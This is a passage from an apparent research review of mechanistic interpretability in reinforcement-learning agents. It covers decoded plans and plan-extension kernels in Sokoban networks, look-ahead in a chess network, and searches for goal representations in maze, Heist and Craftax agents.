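The trained vectors had higher success rates than the random ones in every case, but the random ones varied widely. Five success rates can only have a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 points if at least one of them is about 70% or higher, so at least one set of random vectors steered the agent onto the long path in most of the levels. Each level has only two paths, so any large disturbance along the short one may push the agent onto the long one. When the researchers left out the "never" vectors and added only the direction vectors, success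 fell much more in Agent-Shortcut levels than in Box-Shortcut levels, which suggests that the agent's own route depends heavily on which squares it avoids.

The result for boxes at layer 3 is the most convincing in the table because random vectors almost never worked there. Oddly, the box probes were most accurate at layer 2, so the layer that encodes a plan best is evidently not always the one with the most control over it.

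In a further experiment, the researchers tried to help the agent instead of hindering it. They built 200 levels like the corridor levels above, none of which the agent could solve without thinking steps. Adding a vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the nearer box out of the way, let the agent solve levels that it otherwise failed. General disruption does not easily explain this, because the agent still had to complete the whole level. The effect depended on the layer. At layer 2, the vector for the agent's path worked well, but the one for the box did no better than a random vector.

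### When the plans appear in training

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million transitions for the first 50 million, a fifth of the training run. They trained new one-square probes for each checkpoint and measured their macro F1. They also tested each checkpoint on 1,000 medium-difficulty levels, with and without five thinking steps, and counted how many more levels it solved with the thinking steps.

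Across checkpoints, the two measurements were strongly correlated. The agent began to benefit reliably from thinking steps only once the probes could decode its future moves and pushes well. The researchers first report this result for the final layer, then extend it to all three layers in an appendix.

The same appendix tracks the concepts and the refinement of plans separately. Probes could read the concepts early in the run, although after 50 million transitions their scores were still somewhat below those for the finished agent. The researchers measured plan refinement as the rise in macro F1 between the first and fifteenth ticks of thinking time. The ability to refine plans also appeared early, and the checkpoints that had it tended to be those that solved more levels when given extra time. This link is closer than the one in the main result because it connects the benefit of thinking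 to changes in the plan while the agent thinks.

This is still only a correlation. Almost everything about an agent improves early in training, so a general gain in skill could have raised both the probe scores and the benefit of thinking steps, producing much the same plot. The 50 points also come from a single training run in which neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same network, so the points amount to far fewer than 50 independent tests.

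Probe scores are harder to compare across checkpoints in Sokoban than in chess. A chess concept has the same value for a position at every checkpoint, but the Sokoban labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers had to collect new episodes for each checkpoint. An unskilled agent wanders, and its wandering may be hard to predict from any activations. Some of the rise in probe scores could therefore come from the agent's behaviour becoming more regular, rather than from its activations representing plans better. Comparing each checkpoint's score with a raw-observation baseline for the same checkpoint would help to separate these two causes.

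The benefit from thinking steps is also an imperfect measure of planning. A checkpoint that can hardly play won't solve many more levels with 15 more ticks, and one that already solves nearly every level has little to gain. Another of the researchers' agents, with one layer and nine ticks per step, solved 84.9% of unseen levels after 100 million transitions. Its decoded plans improved during five thinking steps, and altering the plans changed its route. But those steps let it solve only 0.8% more of the medium-difficulty levels, so someone judging by that gain alone might have concluded that it barely planned.

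The interventions support a causal link between plans and moves in the finished agent, since adding the right vectors could replace thinking time in the corridor levels. But the researchers didn't intervene on the checkpoints, so they can't say when the plans began to guide the agent's moves. Repeating the Box-Shortcut test every million transitions would show whether the vectors start to affect the agent's moves when the concepts become readable or only later. Training several agents would also help, because if the plans appeared at different times in different runs, the benefit of thinking steps should shift with them.

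### Other networks and another game

The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, which may make this kind of planning unusually easy to learn. The researchers therefore repeated parts of the study on other agents, including a DRC with nine layers and a single tick per step, which is a fairly ordinary recurrent network. It encoded the concepts robustly in only a few of its later layers. Attempts to change a box's route worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, even though the probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8.

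They also trained a 24-block ResNet for 250 million transitions. This network passes each observation through a fixed stack of layers and has no memory from one step to the next. Probes for box pushes improved up to about layer 10 and probes for the agent's movements up to about layer 16, and each declined after its peak. This fits a process that settles the boxes' routes before the agent's path, with successive layers serving the same function as successive ticks. In two of the four levels that the researchers illustrate, the decoded plan was a working solution by layer 10. Interventions succeeded most clearly at the first layer, where the probes had not yet reached their highest accuracy. The vectors had to be four times as strong as in the main experiment, and the researchers call their evidence for planning in this agent preliminary.

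The evidence from Mini PacMan is weaker. In this game, the agent eats food in a 13-by-13 maze while ghosts chase it, and it can eat the ghosts for a while after swallowing a pill. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC with three layers and three ticks for 250 million transitions. Probes for the agent's approach direction over the rest of the episode found little. After some experimentation, they could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. They could not tell whether the network stored only these visits, each at its own square, or also stored the directions, spread over neighbouring squares. The decoded paths often led towards a pill or an edible ghost and changed as the game went on. Their conference slides call this planning with a changing horizon. They report no interventions for this agent, so the paths could be forecasts that play no part in choosing its moves.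 They also chose the 16-step window after the first concept had failed, so it needs a test on a new agent.

Sokoban and Mini PacMan both take place on small grids. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* describes planning-like behaviour in model-free recurrent agents that look for food and avoid predators in larger, open-ended environments. This suggests that the behaviour, at least, is not limited to grid puzzles.

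### AI researchers repeat the study

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) checked the Sokoban findings by giving six language-model agents the game, a trained Sokoban agent and the question of whether such an agent forms internal plans. The six agents worked without internet access in Station, an environment where they choose research directions, run experiments and write papers for one another. Du and Chung had divided the original paper's main findings into 11 items beforehand, and they counted an item as recovered only if the final report stated it and gave evidence.

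| Type of finding | Items | Average share recovered over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | 4 | 99.1% |
| How plans form and change | 4 | 63.9% |
| Interventions | 3 | 60.5% |
| All | 11 | 75.8% |

Two other automated research systems, in four configurations, recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. Station's recovery fell to 57.9% when Du and Chung removed the supervising agent and the periodic self-reviews that discouraged its agents from changing direction. The loss was largest for the interventions, which depend on finding suitable concepts and then building on them.

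Language models recovered the probing results almost perfectly, so the results are unlikely to depend on a quirk of the original code. This is weaker evidence than an independent replication, because the original paper may have been in the models' training data, as Du and Chung acknowledge, and Chung is an author of both papers. The scoring looks sound, since an author of the Sokoban paper agreed with the automated marks in 64 of 66 cases without knowing which system had written which report. But the marks measure agreement with the original findings, so they could not reveal an error in those findings.

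Station's agents also received only one trained checkpoint, and none of the 11 items concerned training, so the exercise does not test when the plans appear. Station's agents also did not find that the Sokoban agent searches from both ends, a claim that Bush and colleagues based mainly on watching arrows grow in selected levels. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) have since looked for the planning procedure in the weights of a similar Sokoban network, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

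## Reading the planning algorithm from the weights

Bush and colleagues decoded plans in which routes grew from boxes and targets until they met, but the probes did not show what computation extended the routes. The weights are the same in every level, so a mechanism found in them should also operate in untested levels, and researchers can check it by changing the weights.

Taufeeque and colleagues attempted this for another Sokoban agent of the same design. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had trained the agent for 2 billion steps, eight times as long as Bush and colleagues trained theirs, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues compare the agent's 1.28 million weights with the 124 million of GPT-2 small, an early language model, in their conference slides for *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*.

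### Channels that hold planned moves

A channel is one of the 32 numbers that each layer stores per square, taken across all the squares, so it forms a map of the board. The three layers have 96 channels between them. The researchers inspected every one by hand and sorted them into groups:

| Group | Channels | What they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which the agent will push a box from each square |
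| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave each square |
| Combined path | 29 | Planned moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entities | 8 | Mainly the targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | No pattern that the researchers could identify |

The first three groups are the path channels. If a "box right" channel is active at a square, the agent will push a box to the right when the box gets there. Some channels signal this with strongly negative values instead, and many of the maps are offset from the board by one square, which the researchers corrected for. A single activation is often enough to decode a planned push, whereas Bush and colleagues had to combine 32.

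Short-term path channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term path channels predict moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both kinds when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A short-term channel holds the first push while a long-term channel holds the second. Once the agent has made the first push, the short-term channel for that direction stops suppressing the other direction, and the second push moves into a short-term channel.

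### How a route grows

A convolution kernel is a small grid of weights that the network applies in the same way at every square. Leaving out the ConvLSTM's gates, a 3-by-3 kernel K turns a channel's activations a into

a′(x, y) = Σ K(i, j) · a(x+i, y+j), with i and j each running over −1, 0 and 1

Suppose a "box right" channel feeds back into itself through a kernel whose only large weight is K(−1, 0), the weight for the left-hand neighbour. Every active square then activates the square to its right, which extends the route forwards. If the large weight is K(1, 0) instead, the route extends backwards. The network has both kinds of kernel, which the researchers call plan extension kernels.

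The table below shows a simplified corridor of six squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6. To solve it, the agent must push the box right from each of squares 1 to 5. The kernels that process the picture of the board start the route at both ends.

| | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After one update | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
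| After two updates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On its own, the forward kernel would extend the route past the target. Other parts of the network prevent this by adding negative values at targets and obstacles.

Separate kernels let a route turn a corner by passing activation from, say, a "box down" channel to a "box right" channel. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so routes tend to turn only when they can't continue straight.

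Taufeeque and colleagues describe the extension kernels as part of a learned transition model, because the kernels encode where a box ends up after a push. The agent learned this partial model even though its model-free design did not include one.

### Choosing a route and abandoning a dead end

A box may have two equally good routes to its target, one going down then right and the other going right then down. In a level the researchers built to show this, both routes are visible at tick 1 of step 0 (they number steps and ticks from zero), and the "down" and "right" channels are about equally active at the box's square. Kernels between the short-term channels make each direction suppress the others at the same square, while each direction reinforces itself. By tick 2 of step 1, four ticks later, "down" has won because its channels reinforce themselves slightly more strongly than the "right"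 channels do. When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

Dead ends involve the same extension kernels. The researchers traced one dead end on a 20-by-20 board, which has four times the area of the training boards.

| Time | State of the plan |
|---|---|
| Step 1, tick 0 | One route is growing forwards from the box and another backwards from the target. |
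| Next few steps | The backward route reaches a junction. It could turn there, but the straight kernels are stronger, so it carries straight on. |
| Step 5, tick 1 | The route has turned at one wall and run into a second. The activation at the second wall is negative. |
| Next few steps | The negative value spreads back along the route and weakens it at the junction, so the other branch starts to grow. |
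| Step 9, tick 1 | The new branch has joined the route from the box, and the plan is complete. |

The plan took 12 ticks to get from the dead end to a complete route. The kernels that had extended the route also carried the negative value back along it, so the network needed no separate backtracking mechanism. When the researchers made the negative values near the second wall positive, the plan went through the wall.

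### Testing the account

To test whether the path channels carry the plan from step to step, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored and let the network recompute it from the current picture and the remaining channels. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also tried 37 of them chosen at random, which still cut the share by 41.3%.

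They then edited channels to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with those from the 2024 study's probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels | 98.9% to 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

In these rates, a test counts as a success if the researchers could induce any one of the alternative actions. On a stricter measure, which averages over the alternatives, Taufeeque and colleagues had reported 49.3% for the box probe in 2024. Using channels instead of probes raises the success rate slightly for boxes and by a large amount for the agent's own moves. The researchers attribute the gain to probes also putting weight on channels that merely vary along with the plan. The near-perfect score for next-action channels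 is less informative, because those channels sit just before the output.

The researchers tested backtracking in 512 levels, looking for moments when part of a plan lost more than half its activation right after the activation at a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers note that short-term channels also go negative when one direction suppresses another, which would lower the second figure, but they didn't separate those cases.

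 The account also suggested a way to improve the agent. On large boards, it failed because its plans faded as they grew longer, which suggested that the kernels were too weak for long routes. Multiplying the kernels that update the memory by 1.2 let the agent solve zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, where it had previously failed above 15 by 15. (The paper's main text also credits a factor of 1.4 with solving a 40-by-40 level, but its appendix shows a plan stuck in a loop at that setting.)

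### What the account leaves out

The researchers call their work a partial reverse-engineering. They could not label 21 of the 96 channels (22%), though this figure doesn't measure the share of the computation left unexplained, and some of the labels they did assign are loose. A regression on the labelled features correlated at about 0.66 with the activations of box-movement channels and 0.48 with those of combined-path channels, which the researchers regard as lower bounds. The clean extension kernels are averages over many kernels, most of which individually differ somewhat from the ideal pattern.

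Two behaviours remain unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns to the first. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change the chosen plan.

It is also unclear how far the network evaluates whole plans. Taufeeque and colleagues present it as a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that pursues a goal by internal reasoning. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and select the one with the highest predicted value. The circuit fits a more local process, in which directions compete at individual squares and the network usually takes the first route to connect. In one test, the researchers started the network with two partly drawn routes, of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. It normally favours short routes because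 they connect sooner, and no one has found evidence that it compares their lengths.

### Pacing in circles

The agent receives a penalty of 0.1 for every step, yet it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels. Half of them began by about the fourth step, according to the later slides. According to the researchers, pacing gives the network more ticks to improve its plan before it makes a push it can't undo.

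The plans were worse when a cycle began. The F1 score of the box probe was 51.1%, compared with 68.1% at matching times in other episodes. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 points otherwise. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced each cycle with an equal number of thinking steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

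An agent that simply hesitated while its plan was unsettled would also produce much of this evidence. The researchers therefore trained new agents that could wait in place for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more these agents waited, while the total number of steps spent waiting or circling stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that training rewarded the delay itself. It doesn't show that the network represents its behavior as pacing, and a probe for whether the agent was in a cycle did little better than always guessing the same answer.

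The 2024 study also tracked how much the agent benefited from thinking time during training, measuring the benefit as the success rate with eight thinking steps minus the rate with none. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps. It grew a little more until 200 million steps, then levelled off on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. The researchers speculate that the agent had learned when to pause by itself on medium levels. There was also less room for improvement on those levels, because the success rate without thinking steps rose from 47.9% at 100 million steps to 76.6% at the end.

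### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers have also found look-ahead in a much larger network, though they describe it in less detail. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. The network is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 109 million weights and 15 layers. It has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, and attention heads pass information between the squares. The researchers switched off the engine's tree search, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network. Unlike the Sokoban agent, this network had learned to imitate the results of a search.

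The study used 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not. In each puzzle, the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. If the network looks ahead, the square where the third move lands should affect its choice of first move.

The researchers tested this with activation patching. They changed one detail of the position, for example by adding a piece, and copied the resulting activations for a single square into the network's run on the original position. At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the squares with no obvious role, the largest effect averaged 0.55.

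They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. Setting the connection between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and usually had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

These interventions show where the network holds information about a future move and that its choice depends on that information. They don't show how the network finds the future move, whereas the extension kernels do explain this for Sokoban. The puzzles were also selected to favour look-ahead. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest.

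*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis and found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far the network looked ahead varied greatly with the position, and it seemed to consider several lines of play.

But look-ahead does not always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move each layer would choose if the later layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer chose the right move but the final output was wrong. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles, with somewhat smaller causal effects. The late layers had shifted towards safer moves, and steering the network against that preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. Since 87.3% of the puzzles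 involve a sacrifice, a general push towards aggressive play would probably help with many of them. The result still shows that a network can compute a solution and then play a different move.

### Forecasts in a foraging agent

The evidence from foraging agents is weaker. For *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute and elsewhere trained a recurrent agent to survive on a 96-by-96 grid by finding food and water and avoiding predators. The agent saw only the area around it, and after each death it started in a new arena.

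The agent first explored in loops that returned to its starting point, then moved more directly between food patches it had already found. It tended to return to patches it had visited recently or that had supplied more food. A decoder trained on the agent's memory could predict the agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead, which the researchers interpret as a strong sign of planning.

As with the forecasts decoded from OpenAI Five, the agent might be predictable without planning, and decoding the positions can't show that the agent uses them. The decoder was a recurrent network, so it may have done some of the forecasting. The researchers had also trained the agent to track its own position, which is a good starting point for predicting where it will be next.

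### Tracing the circuit through training

For the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues traced one part of the circuit through earlier checkpoints, the kernels that make directions compete. They measured the average weight from each direction's channels to themselves (self) and to the other directions' channels (cross), and combined the two:

score = (self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

The score was about −1 for the first 10 million steps, then rose to +1 by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. The researchers describe this as a rapid phase transition. But the score equals +1 whenever self is positive and cross is negative, so weights of 0.001 and −0.001 give the same score as the final values of roughly 0.5 and −0.2. The jump therefore marks a change of sign, and the weights kept growing long afterwards. Competition between directions could have begun to affect the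 agent's moves at 19 million steps or much later.

The published measurements do not track the extension kernels or the response to walls in the same way. For example, an early network might extend routes but be unable to retreat from dead ends, and this would not show in the competition score. The channel labels also come from the finished network and, like old probes, may not fit earlier checkpoints.

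A fuller history would need the channels to be relabelled at every checkpoint. The researchers have an automatic labelling method, which they used to find similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random seeds. It labels a channel by how well the channel predicts the agent's later moves, so it could miss a plan that an agent early in training forms but does not follow. This is a practical concern because, in the chess results, late layers override solutions that earlier layers have found.

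Researchers would also have to repeat the interventions at each checkpoint. For instance, removing the competition kernels at 10, 19 and 70 million steps would show when the agent starts to depend on them and whether the benefit of thinking time depends on them too. Doing the same for the other four networks would show whether the parts of the circuit develop in a consistent order, which cannot be determined from their finished weights.

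## How an agent represents what it is pursuing

The Sokoban agent's plans all move boxes to targets, and the game has no other goal. In a game with several possible destinations, an agent might store its goal in a separate part of the network, much as a satnav stores an address. This would be a goal representation, an internal state that encodes what the agent is pursuing and that redirects the agent when changed. The agent's skills would stay intact after such a change, and a researcher could read the goal at every checkpoint to see how it developed. But an agent could also pursue something through habits spread across the whole policy, with no separate goal to read or edit. Researchers have looked for goal representations in several small game agents, with different results.

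### Channels that follow the cheese

The best-known search, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), used one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In this agent's training mazes, the cheese appeared at random within the top right 5-by-5 squares, rather than always in the corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

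The analysis concentrated on mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the top right corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was further from the top right corner, more steps from the decision square, or further from the decision square in a straight line.

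The straight-line distance to the cheese should not matter to an agent that maximises discounted reward, since the mouse has to walk around the walls. Mini and colleagues take its influence as a sign that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the agent's pursuit of it. But the effect is small. The regression was still right 81.7% of the time without this distance, and the distance's coefficient was zero or had the opposite sign in four of the 13 networks compared.

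The researchers looked for where the network encodes the cheese in a layer about halfway through it. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of the picture, for a total of 32,768 activations. They inspected the channels by eye and picked out 11 whose positive activations moved when the cheese moved.

One test of these channels is resampling, which replaces their activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the location of the other maze's walls should not matter. Across 200 mazes, resampling changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Since the action sometimes changed even when the cheese was in the same place, the channels probably also carry some other information.

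The result was weaker when averaged over all the squares in 30 mazes. Resampling the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% with the cheese in random places and by 0.88% with the cheese in the same place, compared with 0.54% and 0.60% for 11 other channels chosen at random. The researchers had expected a larger contrast, but an average over all squares can hide a big change at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice.

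They then edited the activations directly. Setting a single activation in one of the channels, number 55, to +5.5 often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, even when the real cheese was elsewhere. To measure this, they took the shortest path of t steps to a chosen square and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities of its steps:

P = [π(a₀|s₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · … · π(a_{t−1}|s_{t−1})]^{1/t}

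Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average P of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. If each step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would have a 1.3% chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong move, and at 0.695 it would have a 2.6% chance. The mouse can still arrive after a wrong move, so neither P nor these chances measure how often it arrives.

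The edits worked best for squares near the usual route to the top right and much less well for distant ones. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The researchers describe the representation as redundant, distributed and only partly retargetable.

### A goal or a belief about the cheese?

Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", which is the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in the same maze:

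v = g(with cheese) − g(without cheese)

They computed v with the mouse at its starting square and subtracted it from the activations at every later position. Across 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. In many mazes, the mouse moved exactly as it would have without the cheese. Adding v had no effect. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. Subtracting v therefore seems to hide the cheese at one location, rather than make the mouse less interested in cheese.

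Channel 55 raises a similar doubt. An earlier post about the project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), treated the channel as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivations". A reader asked why it was not simply the agent's belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that any motivation must consist of computations that are not themselves motivations, and that a component which draws the mouse towards wherever the cheese is would count as part of one. The reader accepted this but doubted that editing beliefs could reliably control a smarter agent, because changing a belief could affect complicated plans unpredictably.

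When the researchers copied activations into the cheese-tracking channels from a maze whose cheese was far from the top-right corner, the mouse ignored that location and went to the corner. So these channels encode a place where the mouse might go, and other parts of the network determine whether it goes there. Reading channel 55 shows where the cheese is, but not whether the mouse is pursuing it.

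The pull towards the corner is harder to locate. The researchers made a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a copy in which they had opened a path to the extreme top right. Adding it drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Adding this vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined a maze network from the same source and found that it still headed for the top right when there was no cheese. In its early layers, they saw activation maps that highlighted the mouse but none that highlighted the cheese. This is compatible with cheese channels that form deeper in the network, though they looked at only a few mazes and did not intervene.

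### Shard theory's predictions

The maze project was meant to test shard theory, a hypothesis about how reinforcement learning produces goals. According to this theory, a reward strengthens the computations that led to it, mainly for situations like the one in which the agent earned it. Training therefore produces many separate influences on the agent's decisions, called shards, each active in certain contexts. The mouse might have one shard that draws it to cheese and another that draws it to the top right, with the cheese shard strongest where the mouse found cheese during training. The main alternative is that the agent pursues one fixed objective everywhere.

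Before the team published its results, Alex Turner, who supervised the project and writes as TurnTrout, asked readers to predict them in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. Readers had to divide their confidence between three possibilities: a single objective that the network plans towards, several goals that depend on context, and something weirder than either. One reader gave the single objective 0.5%, and another wrote that it would be surprising. Turner also asked whether someone could edit the agent's goals without harming its ability to solve mazes. One reader thought this about 12% likely, not counting edits that only change where the agent sees the cheese. That exclusion anticipated the later dispute about channel 55.

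Turner and colleagues used shard theory to predict the effect of straight-line distance before they looked for it. The strong effect of the cheese's distance from the top right also fits the theory. One commenter on the post argued that the results count against the view that training selects whichever goal earns the most reward. In training, the mouse had to find the cheese within the top right region, so strict selection for reward should have taught it to go to the cheese wherever it was. Another commenter doubted that anyone holds this view so strictly, since it would also predict that the agent memorises its training mazes.

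The results fit shard theory, but they don't test it severely. In some mazes, the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner. Turner and colleagues at first treated these as exceptions, then concluded that the agent's goals were richer than they had thought. Shards have no agreed definition in terms of a network's parts, so it is hard to say what result would have counted against the theory. An agent that pursued only cheese, but had learned to use the cheese's position only in familiar parts of the maze, might behave in much the same way. Another reader expected that, as agents become more capable, treating them as pursuing a single goal would predict their behaviour better than shards do, but the maze agent is too weak to settle this.

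### Four targets that share the same channels

Channels that track one target may occur only in games with one target. Researchers at the University of Cape Town therefore studied Heist, a maze game in which the agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open locks on the way to a gem. They trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers instead of 15, for about 800 million steps, after which it finished almost every level.

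Researchers placed each key and the gem in turn at the end of the same T-shaped maze and recorded each channel's average activation as the agent walked towards the object. They found no channel that by itself encoded a particular target, such as the blue key or the gem. The same channels were active for all four targets in nearly the same pattern, with an average correlation of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next. The overall level of activation differed between targets.

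If the activation level encodes the target, shifting it might change which target the agent pursues. The researchers built a cross-shaped maze without locks and put one target in each arm, so the agent could collect any of them first. They then added the same number to every activation in a layer. The layers run from conv1a, the earliest, to conv4a.

| Layer | Number added | What the agent collected first |
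|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key in 93% of trials |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key in 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key in 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key in 75% |

The agent could still navigate the maze, but the researchers could not predict which shift would send it to which target. In conv4a a negative shift sent it to the red key, while in conv2a a positive shift did.

Activations at individual squares helped explain the levels. In one conv4a channel, activations were strongly negative in parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and jumped to near zero around each key once the agent had collected it. The channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Adding a positive number makes the activations look like those from later in the episode, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This does not explain the shifts that led to the red key.

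The researchers tested the idea by setting the activations in three of the four arms to zero. The agent went to the remaining arm in 100% of tests, even though nothing blocked the others. When they shuffled the targets between the arms, it still avoided the arms they had set to zero, whatever those arms contained. Thirteen of the layer's 32 channels were enough to produce this effect. The negative activations therefore seem to mark places worth visiting. The researchers also describe them as suppressing future targets, but if they did, removing them should have drawn the agent to those arms.

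A search for one channel per goal would have failed in this agent, even though it is easy to redirect what the agent pursues. The edit also targets places rather than kinds of object, so it can keep the agent out of an arm but contains no instruction such as "collect the green key".

The researchers also trained probes to predict the agent's current target and its next direction of movement. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent.

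| What the probe predicts | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 20.0 | 96.6 | 99.3 | 97.6 | 87.5 | 76.8 | 20.4 |
| Direction | 25.1 | 42.7 | 63.6 | 51.7 | 62.9 | 67.3 | 21.1 |

The last three layers are fully connected, meaning every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. The researchers infer that the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers turn it into a direction, but direction was already about as readable in conv3a as in fc1, so the division isn't that clean. High scores for the current target don't prove that the network stores a goal, because the keys always come in the same order and the next one can be deduced from those that remain. The low score at conv1a may partly reflect a poor probe, since some single channels in that layer detected a particular key or the gem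 with over 90% accuracy.

The four targets might still have separate representations, as four directions that share the same channels. Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate such mixtures. The researchers trained five autoencoders for each of two layers, with four times as many features as the layer had channels. The agent performed about as well with the activations the autoencoders rebuilt as with the originals, but the features did not specialise. A single feature could send the agent to several different targets, depending on how strongly the researchers activated it. This makes a hidden set of one-target features less likely but does not rule one out, because these autoencoders processed each position on the map separately and would have missed a feature spread over several positions.

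### Edits that take the agent outside its normal range

Most of the successful edits to single channels and features in Heist required activations above the 99.9th percentile of their normal values. The uniform shifts also put the network into states it would not reach in ordinary play. The researchers acknowledge that such an edit may work through a pathway the agent does not normally use to choose its target. An edit like that would change the agent's behavior but reveal little about how it normally makes the choice.

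Setting activations to zero gives better evidence because zero is within the normal range. The combination is still unusual, though, since the agent doesn't normally see a key in a part of the maze that its activations mark as finished. The value of +5.5 in channel 55, which Mini and colleagues tuned by hand on one maze, may also create an unusual state. Their resampling test is less likely to do so because it used activations copied from real mazes.

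The Cape Town researchers saved 60 checkpoints during training, but most of their results come from a single checkpoint. They confirmed that the negative activations also mark regions of the maze at other checkpoints, although the roles of particular channels drifted. So if an edit that works on the finished agent fails on an earlier checkpoint, the representation may be in different channels rather than missing.

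### Reflexes in a Craftax agent

No one has found a goal in the activations of the agent described in *Searching for Goals*. This agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, where it must survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools. It is a model-free transformer with about 5 million weights that can look back over its past observations. The researchers trained it for a billion steps, and chose Craftax because the game has many possible goals and might encourage long-range reasoning about them.

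The researchers trained linear probes to predict which of several likely goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were baseline probes that used only the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make its next step obvious. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

They conclude that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals internally. The probe scores alone can't establish this, because when the observation already predicts the goal well, a probe has little room to do better even if the network stores the goal. The failed interventions are stronger evidence, though they tested only the directions that the probes found. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues could redirect the agent's own movements much more often by editing channels than by using probes.

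The researchers had more success with the weights:

1. They trained the finished agent for another 50 million steps with a new reward, for example one that it received only for killing cows. They penalised changes to the weights, so that most would stay close to their old values.
2. They ranked the weights by how much they had changed and copied only the most-changed ones into the original agent.
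3. They ran the resulting agent for 1,000 episodes and measured how much of the new reward it earned.

Copying 500 to 50,000 of a retrained agent's 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) into the original agent was enough for the original to do as well as the retrained one. With 1% of the weights copied, the original agent would hunt cows, craft torches or build bridges across water, depending on which retrained agent the weights came from.

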